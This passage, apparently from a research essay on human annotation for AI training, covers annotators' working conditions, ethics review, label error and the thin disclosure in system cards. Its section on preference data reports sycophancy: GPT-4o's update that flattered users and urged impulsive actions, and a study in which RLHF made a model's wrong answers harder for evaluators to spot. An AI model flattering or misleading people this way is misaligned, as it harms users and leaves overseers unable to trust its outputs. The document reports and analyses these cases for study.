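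None of the three could do much for an annotator who trains a replacement. Under the Common Rule, review boards are meant to leave aside the long-range effects of applying research. Labour inspectors don't decide which machines a company may build, and data protection law covers personal data. Collective bargaining has achieved more. In 2024, contractors who worked on Google Help for the outsourcing company Accenture won a union contract that bans software that monitors keystrokes and mouse movements. The contract doesn't prevent replacement, but it requires the company to give 30 days' notice of layoffs and pay six weeks' severance.

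### How well protective measures work

Warnings are the easiest protection to provide, but they help only if workers can act on them. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) reports that crowdwork platforms offer few built-in ways to anticipate or avoid harmful tasks. A label such as "sensitive content" could mean swearing or a murder, so warnings need to be specific to be useful. They also need to appear before workers spend unpaid time qualifying for a task.

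An opt-out works best when people lose nothing by leaving. In *Going PLACES* (2026), students testing image generators could drop out at any time without consequences. The researchers also advised them to work in short sessions and take breaks. Kim and colleagues promised full pay even to people who stopped early, and one participant stopped ten minutes before the end. Workers paid only for finished tasks don't have the same freedom to stop, even if their consent form says they do.

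The difference between daily and less frequent viewing gives exposure limits a plausible basis, but no controlled trial has established a safe dose. *STEMTOX* (2025), which built a dataset of toxic memes, limited annotators to 50 memes a day and held a daily 15-minute wellbeing session. That limit is feasible for an academic dataset, but a vendor that pays by the task would also have to offer harmless work for the remaining hours, or the limit would reduce annotators' pay.

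The evidence on counselling is mixed. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who used their employer's wellbeing services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, but did not differ significantly in general distress or wellbeing. Most respondents (60.6%) said the services made them feel heard or valued. Those who worried about confidentiality were more distressed, perhaps because they held back in sessions or because distressed people worry more. A counsellor who reports to the employer may therefore be of limited use.

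*Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) followed 311 moderators at the outsourcing company TaskUs, which gave them paid time for resilience training. Secondary trauma stayed almost level, at about 21 on a scale from 10 to 50, while burnout rose by about one point. The researchers, all TaskUs employees, see this as consistent with a protective effect. But the study had no control group, and the company had screened applicants for resilience before hiring them. The moderators had been in the job for an average of two months when they were first measured, so some harm might already have occurred. Only 131 people remained in the final comparison, and those who suffered most may have left.

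The authors thought it unethical to withhold the training from a control group, but they could have compared two versions of it, as they suggest for future research, or introduced it at different times in different offices. In an unusual form of oversight, TaskUs's own ethics board, chaired by an outside researcher, exempted the study as an analysis of existing anonymous data, although the same authors had run the surveys for research. The workers gave written consent, but the exemption resembles the separation of data collection from analysis that Kaushik and colleagues criticise.

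Changing the material may help. Savio and colleagues cite studies in which blurring or filtering images reduced negative feelings without slowing moderators down. They also cite an attempt to cheer moderators up with cute or awe-inspiring pictures during breaks, but experienced moderators reported more stress afterward. Blurring can't help someone who has to write abusive messages. Pendse and colleagues suggest that red-teamers could adapt methods from actors, who also have to play cruel people and then leave the role. Kim and colleagues offered a guided meditation and a debriefing after the task, but they measured distress before both, so their results can't show whether either worked.

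### The Partnership on AI's guidance

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation whose members include large AI companies, has published guidelines for buying data work. It advises developers to pay all workers above the local living wage and to run a pilot before starting a project. A pilot could reveal that a task takes twice as long as expected or upsets people. Developers should also choose suitable workers, give them tested instructions and provide a regular channel for their questions. The guidelines are voluntary, and workers can't enforce them.

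AWU-CWA and TechEquity list this guidance with several other standards for data work and conclude that no major technology company has implemented the policies they recommend. DeepMind has at least tried. It worked with the Partnership on AI to apply the guidelines to its own research, and the two published an account of the process in 2022. But that account is their own, and it covers projects that DeepMind's researchers commissioned, not the much larger workforce that rates Google's products through vendors.

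In the union's survey, workers at GlobalLogic and its subcontractors, many of them on Google projects, described unclear instructions and sensitive tasks that they felt forced to accept. A company can therefore follow the guidance in its research laboratory while its suppliers ignore it. An outside auditor could check whether suppliers comply by comparing their pay records and instructions with the guidance, but developers rarely publish those records or instructions.

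## How working conditions and question design affect preference labels

Poor working conditions might also produce poor labels, which would give developers a self-interested reason to improve those conditions. Nobody appears to have compared labels from projects with ethics review to labels from similar projects without it, so the overall effect of weak oversight is unknown. Researchers have tested particular conditions, such as pay and instructions, mostly on tasks with a right answer. Preference labels are harder to assess because an unusual choice may reflect either carelessness or a sincere minority preference.

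### Pay and instructions

Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, randomly assigned 307 annotators to label images using clear rules, incomplete rules, or a vague standard they had to interpret themselves. All earned £4.50, and some in each group could earn another £3 for accuracy. Clear rules improved accuracy by 14% compared with the vague standard, while the bonus improved it by 3%. Because the instructions were assigned at random, they very probably caused the difference in accuracy between those groups. The unclear instructions that GlobalLogic workers described in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey may therefore have made the labels its customers received less accurate.

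Clear rules may not improve preference labels. A rule such as "choose the shorter answer if both are correct" would make annotators agree more often, but partly by replacing their taste with the developer's. That is fine if the developer wants to enforce a company standard, but not if the goal is to learn what people like.

The best evidence on pay comes from an older study, *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), in which Ho, Suri and colleagues paid 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers 50 cents each to proofread an article containing 20 planted spelling mistakes. Workers offered another dollar for finding enough of the mistakes caught 1.3 more on average than workers offered no bonus. An unconditional extra dollar had about the same effect. In further experiments, bonuses helped only on tasks where more effort led to better work.

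This may explain why other studies found different effects of pay. *DialCrowd 2.0* (2022) lists some that found better data with higher pay, one that found improvement only up to a point, and several in which pay changed the speed of the work but not its quality. A bonus could plausibly improve comparisons where careful reading can reveal a factual error in a chatbot's answer, but it could do little for a choice between two poems. Very high pay may even lower quality. A worker quoted in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) said that it makes people rush to finish as many tasks as possible before others take them.

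Paying a bonus for good preference labels also requires a way to recognise them. Rewarding agreement with the majority would penalise anyone with unusual tastes. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend mixing in check questions that look like ordinary comparisons but have an answer almost everyone would agree on. In their experiments on the crowdwork platform Prolific, these questions revealed annotators' behaviour better than traditional attention checks did.

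### Speed, fatigue and distress

The evidence on time pressure is mostly indirect. In Laux and colleagues' experiment, the most accurate group took 3.4 seconds per image, 32% longer than the fastest group, which had the vague standard and no bonus. A quota that forced annotators to work faster might therefore reduce accuracy, but the researchers did not test this because they varied the instructions and pay, not the time allowed.

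Evidence on fatigue is also weak. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three annotators through successive batches of text. The average number of times they gave the same label in a row rose from about 1.4 or 1.5 at first to between 1.7 and 1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches, and agreement between annotators fell. Tired people might well repeat a label without thinking, but the later batches could also have contained more similar texts in a row. Only two of the three annotators showed a consistent trend. Randomly assigning breaks would be a better test of fatigue.

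Distress might change what annotators prefer as well as how carefully they work. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that people under sustained strain may favour answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. A chatbot trained on their labels could become too validating with users in distress. The paper presents this as a hypothesis, since most evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling. Testing it directly would require vendors' and developers' records of what each annotator had seen before each choice.

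### Annotators who use AI

Some people paid for their own judgment use a chatbot instead. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on two platforms in July and August 2025. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk for copying questions and pasting in outside text, pasting text for every open question, or admitting to using AI. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some were working together or were the same person.

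Low pay can't explain the difference between the platforms, because both groups earned $1.25, or $15 an hour. A longer survey didn't lead to more AI use either. The researchers flagged only 2% of Prolific participants who took a ten-minute version for AI use. They found no AI use among 50 Prolific participants asked to avoid it, but this could be chance, because the original group had only four suspected users. On Mechanical Turk, they tried blocking copy and paste, but estimated that at least 27.5% of participants still used AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

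Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowdworkers, 44 reported seeing AI-written answers. The share who actually received such answers may be higher, because AI text is hard to recognise, or lower, because some researchers judged by writing style alone. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to answer parts of the survey.

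These figures are for written answers, so they can't be used to estimate how often annotators use AI for preference labels. They are more relevant to the rubrics and example answers that experts write, where AI use would mean a developer had paid for human expertise and received another model's output. Annotators may be less tempted to cheat on preference labels, since a click takes little effort, but cheating is also harder to detect because an annotator who asks a chatbot which answer is better doesn't need to paste anything into the form.

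### Random and systematic error

Suppose that 80% of people truly prefer answer A to answer B, but 15% of labels flip at random. This could happen if annotators clicked without reading on 30% of comparisons, because half of those clicks would match their real preference by luck. The developer would then observe

0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.71

or 71% choosing A. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between the two rewards falls from ln(0.80/0.20), or 1.39, to ln(0.71/0.29), or 0.90. The reward model still ranks A above B, but it underestimates how strongly people prefer A. More labels would make the estimate of 71% more precise without bringing it closer to 80%. If the developer knew the error rate, though, it could work backwards to the true figure.

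Now suppose the careless clicks favor longer answers instead of being random. In 15% of cases, annotators pick answer B because it is longer, without reading further. The table compares the two kinds of error for this pair and for a closer pair.

| True share preferring A | 15% of labels flip at random | 15% go to B automatically |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (gap 1.39) | 71% (gap 0.90) | 68% (gap 0.75) |
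| 55% (gap 0.20) | 53.5% (gap 0.14) | 46.8% (gap −0.13) |

In the closer case, the systematic error makes the less popular answer win. The 15% of annotators it affects would otherwise have split 55 to 45, so it changes only about 8% of all labels. Random flips can't reverse a preference on average unless they affect more than half of the labels. Systematic errors also reinforce one another across prompts. A reward model can't learn a rule from errors that follow no pattern, but if annotators often favour long answers, it can learn to score long answers higher on every topic.

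Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show how training could magnify a small bias that annotators share. If strain affected 20% of labels and made annotators 15 percentage points more likely to choose a comforting answer in those cases, the overall preference for that answer would rise by 3 points. The 20% and 15 points are illustrations, since nobody has measured them. If the two answers were otherwise equally popular, the 3-point rise would produce a reward gap of 0.12. An ideally trained chatbot's odds of giving the comforting answer would then rise by a factor of exp(0.12/λ) in the final stage of training, where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With λ at 0.1, the odds would more than triple.

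Checking whether annotators agree doesn't solve this problem, because people who share a bias agree with one another. Similar working conditions also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. In another of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustrations, 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, and the judgments of people in the same group have a correlation of 0.1. Their labels provide about as much evidence as those of 48 independent annotators.

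### The choice-blindness experiment

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether annotators would notice if someone changed their choices. Fifty people on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from a public Anthropic dataset. After some choices, a new page showed the answer they had selected and asked them to explain why it was better. Four times for each person, the page secretly showed the rejected answer instead.

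Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps. They did not notice the other 91%, or at least did not mention them. Thirty-nine of the 50 participants did not object to any of their four swaps. One participant had chosen a fairly full explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, they praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", though it wrongly described Lucifer as a planet.

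The explanations are more mixed than the headline figure suggests. In 21% of swaps, people gave reasons that fitted the substituted answer. In 34.5%, their reasons still fitted the answer they had originally chosen, which suggests they remembered something about it. In another 35.5%, the reasons were too vague to classify, such as "Good response. I like it". Nine participants who had never objected described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards, so some people may have noticed a swap but assumed it was a website error or decided it wasn't worth mentioning.

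A more basic objection is that the website recorded each choice before making the swap, so the label a developer would use was unaffected. Forgetting a choice also doesn't show that it was arbitrary. Someone might choose the better of two restaurant dishes for good reasons and forget a minute later which one it was. Ordinary labelling also rarely hides the rejected answer and asks for a written explanation. The experiment does show that annotators are unlikely to catch a software error that reverses their labels, and that their explanations are a poor check on their choices. Developers may have more reason to worry that participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when random choices would match about half the time.

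To test how bad labels affect reward models, Wu also deliberately reversed some of the labels in the same dataset. Randomly reversing 16.3% of them halved the average reward gap in a small model, and halving it in a larger model took 32.6%. A developer who looked only at accuracy could easily miss the problem, because accuracy on unaltered test labels hardly changed. In the small model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the training labels were wrong and by 4.5 points when 30% were.

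The halved gap is less serious than it sounds because random errors shrink reward gaps even when the ranking stays correct, as the calculation above shows. The 91% figure also doesn't mean that 91% of real labels, or even 16%, are wrong. Wu's results are more troubling for errors concentrated in close comparisons. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels with the smallest reward gaps, the small model changed its choice between answers in 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when Wu reversed the 30% with the largest gaps.

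Wu had a chatbot write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, then used the reward models trained on partly reversed labels to pick the best answer to each. The more labels Wu had reversed, the less these picks improved on a random choice, as judged by a reward model trained on the original labels. At 50% reversals there was no improvement, which was inevitable because labels reversed half the time contain no information. The models trained on reversed labels still gave their own picks higher scores when they had more answers to choose from.

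Replacing annotators with AI judges may not remove the problem. Wu told 15 models that they had preferred the answer they had in fact rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, but the others accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. When Wu instead pressed models to reconsider a choice, they usually changed it. All 15 were weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may behave differently.

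### Annotators who contradict themselves

If a person rates the same answer differently on two occasions, it is unclear which rating a model should learn from. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) argues that developers should find out whether annotators hold a preference before deciding how to combine their labels. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion on, often to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. People also form opinions on the spot, using whatever the question brings to mind. Two annotators can also interpret the same word differently, for example if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other emotionally supportive.

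Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in PRISM, the dataset that links preferences to demographics, and in PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. They paired very similar items rated by the same person and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. This was true of 19.9% of the pairs in PRISM and 35.7% of those in PluriHarms. One PRISM participant rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. A PluriHarms participant gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

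Annotators' inconsistency was also related to what they considered harmful. The more consistent half of PluriHarms annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. A developer's decision about whose labels to keep could therefore change what a model learns to refuse.

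There are several reasons to be cautious about these numbers:

- PRISM participants saw answers from several models at once. A polite greeting might deserve 100 beside a rude one and 50 beside a better one, so different scores need not mean that the person had no preference.
- Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. This could produce part of the link between consistency and high harm ratings.
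- Removing the same number of annotators at random would also change some verdicts, so inconsistency isn't responsible for the whole 18.6%.
- The paper's abstract gives 13 points as the effect of filtering, but this is the difference between the two groups. If they are equally large, dropping the inconsistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone doesn't explain the inconsistencies, because they persisted among annotators who passed attention checks. They accept that many comparisons involve clear differences in quality, where preferences are likely to be stable. They leave open whether filtering annotators would produce a better reward model.

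Filtering out inconsistent annotators could give dogmatic views more influence, because an annotator torn between two defensible views may answer less consistently than a dogmatic one. Accuracy tests may not show this effect. Asking some questions twice is still useful, because it would help the developer see where opinions are unsettled. This is especially important when the developer fits a reward model to each annotator, since that approach relies on each person having stable preferences.

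### Changing answers by changing the question

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Stephane Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues studied how developers could use people's sensitivity to the question. They taught participants a simple game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. They then showed participants pairs of short routes and asked which they preferred.

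Two reasonable ways to compare routes are to add up the points earned so far and to judge how good the driver's decisions were. A driver who turns away from the goal to collect a coin may be ahead on points despite having made a bad decision. An algorithm built on the assumption that people count points will learn the wrong preferences if they are judging decisions.

The researchers tried three ways to bring people's answers closer to what an algorithm assumed:

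1. They displayed each route's points or a measure of its decision quality. Answers moved towards whichever measure people saw, in groups of 39 to 43.
2. They trained people to use one of the measures, with ten people per group. This also worked for both measures in the same game. In a new game, it worked only for points, and the researchers suspect that calculating decision quality had tired people out.
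3. They changed only the question, with nine people per group. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers towards points, compared with "Which path do you prefer?". "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no statistically significant effect.

In a version of the game with random events, a question designed to produce one kind of judgment significantly shifted people's answers towards another, so developers need to test their questions. Most of the changes led to better reward models, which the researchers could check because they had taught everyone the game's true scoring system. However, training people to count points in the original game led to a worse reward model.

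The small groups make the training and wording results uncertain. The statistical tests also compare individual labels, although 50 labels from one person are not independent evidence. The results may not apply to chatbot answers, which, unlike routes in the game, have no agreed scoring system. They also don't show that preferences are unreal. Someone can think, without contradiction, that one route has the better immediate outcome and the other shows better judgment. Similarly, a person could sincerely choose different chatbot answers when asked "Which answer do you like more?" and "Which answer would you be glad to have followed next month?"

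### User ratings and GPT-4o's flattery

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

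OpenAI attributed GPT‑4o's sycophancy partly to user ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reports, citing the company's explanation, that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that the update's changes weakened the influence of the main reward. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Users presumably rated replies sincerely, but a reply that pleases someone at the time can still be bad for them. Flattery pleases many people in the same way, so collecting more ratings would not have removed the error.

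According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers felt the new version was slightly "off" before its release, but nobody had explicitly told them to look for sycophancy. Users in A/B tests rated it well, and OpenAI released it. Those tests relied on users' immediate reactions, so they had much the same weakness as the training signal. The account is OpenAI's own, and outsiders can't rerun the training to find out how much the ratings contributed.

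Paid annotators can make similar mistakes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite a study by Sharma and colleagues, who found in existing preference data that people tended to favour answers that matched the user's views. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports an experiment in which 35 hired evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, judged whether a model's answers about a text were correct. They weren't told which answers came from the model before RLHF and which came after, but they made more errors on the later ones, including accepting more wrong answers. Training on human approval had apparently made the model's mistakes harder to see.

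### Which faults an ethics review would catch

Ethics boards look mainly for risks to participants, so they would catch some causes of bad labels and miss others. The table shows who could do the most about each cause.

| Fault | Ethics board | Survey methodologist | Project manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiring or distressing sessions | Can require breaks and exposure limits | Can test whether labels drift during a session | Can rotate tasks and pay for breaks |
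| Unclear instructions | May notice when reading the study materials | Can ask annotators to explain the task in their own words | Can run a pilot and answer questions |
| Answers that depend on wording | Would rarely notice | Can vary the wording and order at random | Can leave time to test questions |
| Contradictory ratings | Would rarely notice | Can repeat some questions | Can pay for the repeats |
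| AI-written feedback | Can check that monitoring respects privacy | Can design questions that reveal AI use | Can choose a better platform |
| Approval that people later regret | Would rarely notice | Can ask the same people again later | Can delay a release when testers have doubts |

An IRB that reviews a nonexempt study must consider whether the procedures fit a sound research design, because a useless study exposes people to risk without benefit. But when a questionnaire poses little risk, the IRB has little reason to rewrite it. Xu and Malkin's IRB approved their survey, yet most of their Mechanical Turk answers appear to have come from AI. The game experiments also had IRB approval, but this did not prevent the suspected fatigue.

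Protecting annotators can conflict with getting careful labels. An ethics board would probably favor guaranteed pay because it makes it easier for annotators to stop. But in Ho and colleagues' proofreading experiment, workers who couldn't earn a bonus found 1.5 fewer mistakes when they were guaranteed their 50 cents for finding just one. Workers without the guarantee may have tried harder because they feared their work would be rejected. Among workers who could earn a bonus for accuracy, the guarantee made no significant difference, so developers may be able to guarantee basic pay and still get careful work by adding a bonus.

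Monitoring involves a harder trade-off between data quality and annotators' privacy. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes to detect AI use, and they disclosed the recording in their consent form. Vendors can use the same technique on people who depend on the work for their income, as noyb alleges Outlier did. A developer could instead add more check questions, which reveal careless work without recording everything an annotator types, although an annotator using a good chatbot would probably pass them.

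## What alignment results based on human labels can show

Developers also use human labels as evidence that training worked. A company might report that people preferred its new chatbot to the old one in 60% of comparisons, or that reviewers judged 98% of its answers safe. So careless or biased labels can mislead the public about a model as well as spoil its training.

### Win rates, safety ratings and AI judges

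A win rate is the share of comparisons in which judges prefer one model's answer to a rival answer. For *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 annotators each compared the same 400 pairs of answers, one from an AI and one a real answer from an online platform. They chose which answer seemed more human and which they preferred. The majority decided each pair, so the AI's win rate would have been 100% whether 51 or 99 annotators had preferred its answer in every pair.

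A win rate is evidence of which answers people preferred when they read them. Those preferences may be unstable, as the contradictory ratings in PRISM suggest, or may favour answers that are bad for people, as happened with GPT-4o's sycophantic update. Safety ratings measure harm more directly, because annotators judge whether an answer breaks a rule or how much damage it could do.

Where human grading would take too long, researchers often have an AI model grade the answers and check its grades against a smaller set of human labels. For *RideWay* (2026), a test of AI agents that use software tools, people regraded 75 attempts without seeing the AI judges' verdicts. They agreed with the judges on 68, or 91%. All seven disagreements were in two of the study's four model tiers, where agreement was 84%. If the judges' mistakes there mostly went in one direction, they would distort comparisons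 between tiers, and readers couldn't tell this from the 91% figure alone.

Mistakes that affect all models equally do less damage. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), human annotators found that a model had agreed inappropriately with the user in 131 of 299 cases, and an AI grader reported such agreement somewhat more often. The grader would overstate how sycophantic a model is, but if it did so equally for two models, it could still show correctly which is worse.

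### What agreement figures mean

Two annotators sometimes agree by luck. Researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement. In the sycophancy study, two annotators agreed on 90.9% of cases. If each had called 43.8% of cases inappropriate at random, they would have agreed on about 51% (0.438² + 0.562²). Kappa is therefore about 0.81 (0.401/0.492).

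The annotators had discussed the cases they disagreed on before the researchers calculated that agreement figure, so the paper warns that it doesn't measure independent reliability. Without the warning, readers could easily assume the annotators hadn't discussed the cases.

Agreement about preferences is usually lower. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of reports. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time on average (kappa 0.41), and they agreed more about law than about the arts. The researchers treat 71.4% as a practical upper limit for any model trained on these labels.

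A model can agree with people more often than they agree with one another, because it can learn the majority view. The human rate of agreement therefore isn't really a limit on the model's. Suppose that 70% of experts prefer answer A. Two experts chosen at random agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), but a model that always picks A matches a random expert 70% of the time. The paper's model reached 65.7%, so it may have more room to improve than the researchers thought. Similarly, an AI judge that only equals the human rate of agreement may still be making avoidable mistakes.

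Some AI judges fall below even that rate. In *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026), two outside evaluators compared answers to 120 health queries. AI judges agreed with the evaluators less than the evaluators agreed with each other, and the researchers concluded that AI judges may be better used alongside people than in place of them. The comparison puts the AI judges at a slight disadvantage because they mostly scored answers one at a time, while the evaluators saw both.

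### What a reader needs to know

To trust an alignment result based on human labels, readers need to know who the annotators were, how the researchers recruited and paid them, and what the researchers told them. They also need to know whose labels the researchers excluded and how much the remaining annotators agreed with each other.

*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) checked an AI judge against 10,800 labels from three undergraduates at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Each student spent about six hours labeling and received a $75 gift card, the most their department allowed. That is about six seconds per label and $12.50 an hour, less than California's minimum wage for employees. Six seconds may be enough to check a short answer against the correct one, but it would be far too little to compare two long chatbot replies.

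Excluding some judgments can change what a result means. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied whether people like a chatbot to use what it remembers about them. The researchers dropped 151 of 972 judgments because of failed attention checks, incomplete pairs or other abnormal behaviour. When ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later, they preferred the same answer in only 68% of them. Among the 29 comparisons where they had first called one answer slightly better, they chose it again in 17, not much more often than chance. The researchers therefore tested their models only on comparisons where people had called one answer much better. This is a sensible way to test whether a model can learn clear preferences, but the results don't apply to close comparisons. For safety ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent annotators changed some majority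 verdicts on harm.

Missing details also make a study hard to repeat. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* (2026) sought human ratings of AI-generated images that would be comparable with an earlier study's. It could copy that study's instructions and questions, but it had to build its own platform, task assignment method and quality checks because the earlier team hadn't released theirs. It then recruited 249 people on Prolific.

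According to McKee, reporting how researchers treated participants is standard practice in psychology, but few of the AI papers McKee examined did it. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that studies evaluating models, which use labels as evidence, consistently report less about annotation than studies creating datasets. They more often leave out recruitment, pay, training and quality control. Across both kinds of study, authors reported annotators' language proficiency for only 24% of tasks, though a reader would have little reason to trust a rating of a poem without knowing it.

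### Three system cards from September 2026

System cards for new models would do poorly by this standard. The table covers the crowdworker section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the section on safe responses in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and the content safety results in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists a newer card, from October, for Gemini 4 Argon.

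| What a reader needs | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judged | Workers from data work platforms, without a number | "Graders", without saying whether they are people or models | Automated tests, plus manual reviewers and specialist red teams, without numbers |
| Recruitment | Through platforms that accept Anthropic's standards | Not given | Red teams from outside the model's development team |
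| Pay | "Fair and ethical", without rates | Not given | Not given |
| Instructions | Not given | A reference to OpenAI's safety policies | A reference to an earlier card |
| Exclusions | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Agreement | Not given | Not given | Not given |

Anthropic writes that its procurement contracts set out wellness standards for crowdworkers, but outsiders can't normally read those contracts. The section also doesn't link the workers to any particular result. The card gives more detail about biological weapons, including the scales on which experts rated how much the model had helped them (0 to 4) and how feasible the resulting plan was (0 to 3), and a chart showing each expert's rating. It also reports that in a related exercise, the graders could not reliably tell specialist teams' work from generalists'. These details help a reader judge how far to trust the ratings.

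OpenAI reports how often GPT-6 Astra's responses complied with its safety policies in difficult conversations based on real use. A reader would want to know who graded the responses or, if a model did, how well its grades matched those of human graders. For one set of jailbreak tests, which use adversarial prompts to try to get around the model's safety training, OpenAI adds 95% confidence intervals. Such intervals normally reflect how much the result could vary with the choice of test prompts, and they would not widen if the grader were unreliable.

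Google DeepMind states that its content safety scores come from automated tests, "not human evaluation or red teaming". On one test, violations in languages other than English rose by 5.4 percentage points compared with the previous model. The company says manual review found that the losses were overwhelmingly false positives or "not egregious". It therefore relies mainly on human judgment to explain why a bad score isn't worrying, but the model card doesn't say how many answers people reviewed or how often they agreed. The same sentence appears in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), published a month earlier.

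The earlier card also mentions "human behavioural studies" of whether the model can influence people's beliefs and behaviour. If the Common Rule applied, the people in these studies would be human subjects on almost any reading of it. The card doesn't describe them or mention consent, but it refers readers to a separate report on severe risks.

Companies have good reasons to keep some test material secret, since a developer who had seen the questions could train a model to pass them. Those reasons don't justify withholding the number of graders, their pay or how often they agreed, which would be of little use to anyone trying to cheat.

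### Open preference data

Outsiders could check some claims if they had the labels. But according to Lambert, as of 2026 no developer of an open model (one that anyone can download) has both published all its human preference data and explained how it collected them. Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference are the biggest sets a developer has released in recent years. Vendors' standard contracts often forbid customers to publish the data they buy, so a developer that wants to share its labels has to negotiate permission before collecting them.

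Companies with closed models disclose even less. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of an index of AI developers' transparency, gives OpenAI a score of zero for describing how it acquires data. The report quotes a passage about o3 and o4-mini that mentions information provided by "human trainers and researchers" but doesn't say who they are.

Researchers therefore study annotation mostly through academic datasets such as PRISM, or older company data such as the public Anthropic dataset that Wu used. These datasets can show that annotators contradict themselves or favour long answers, but not how often this happened in the labels used to train a current chatbot, whose annotators may have had better training or worse conditions.

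### Why 20,000 labels can be worth 770

Even a published dataset can mislead if it doesn't show which labels came from the same person. Suppose 40 annotators each compare 500 pairs of answers from a new model and an old one, and prefer the new model in 52% of the 20,000 comparisons. If every label were independent, the margin of error would be about 0.7 percentage points, and the new model would clearly be ahead.

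But some annotators may like the new model's style and others may dislike it, so two labels from one person tend to be more alike than two labels from different people. The intraclass correlation measures this similarity. A value of 0.05 means that stable differences between annotators account for 5% of the variation in the labels. The design effect, which shows how much the similarity inflates the variance of the average, is

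1 + (labels per annotator − 1) × intraclass correlation = 1 + 499 × 0.05 = 25.95

Dividing 20,000 by 25.95 gives about 770, so the labels carry about as much information as 770 independent ones for estimating the average preference among people like these annotators. The margin of error grows to about 3.5 points, so the true figure could easily be below 50%.

| Annotators | Labels each | Total labels | Design effect | Equivalent independent labels |
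|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 500 | 20,000 | 25.95 | 771 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 40,000 | 50.95 | 785 |
| 80 | 250 | 20,000 | 13.45 | 1,487 |
| 400 | 50 | 20,000 | 3.45 | 5,797 |

Doubling the number of labels from the same 40 people adds almost no information. However many labels they produce, together they can't provide more information than 800 independent ones (40/0.05). Spreading the same 20,000 labels over 400 people makes them more than seven times as informative. A developer may still prefer a small group, because experienced annotators need less training and follow instructions better.

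The value of 0.05 is an illustration, and the right figure depends on the task. It should be close to zero when careful annotators check facts, so the 10,800 labels from three students in *Flaw or Artifact?* may be much more informative than the formula implies at 0.05. The penalty also shrinks when the same annotators rate two models separately and the researchers compare the scores, since a strict annotator is strict with both. However, the calculation doesn't account for the choice of prompts. The 100 annotators in *Too Good to Be Real?* chose the answer they preferred 40,000 times in total, but they judged only 400 different pairs of answers.

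### Ethics review and other safeguards

Ethics review would probably not catch some of these problems. A review board has little reason to ask whether the labels measure what the researchers say they measure, just as it has little reason to rewrite a low-risk questionnaire.

For *VISTA* (2025), linguistics students checked whether a model's statements were factually correct. The researchers' ethics board decided that this was not human subjects research, but its decision provided no evidence about the labels. The researchers provided that evidence by describing how they recruited and instructed the students and by reporting an agreement of 0.832 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement.

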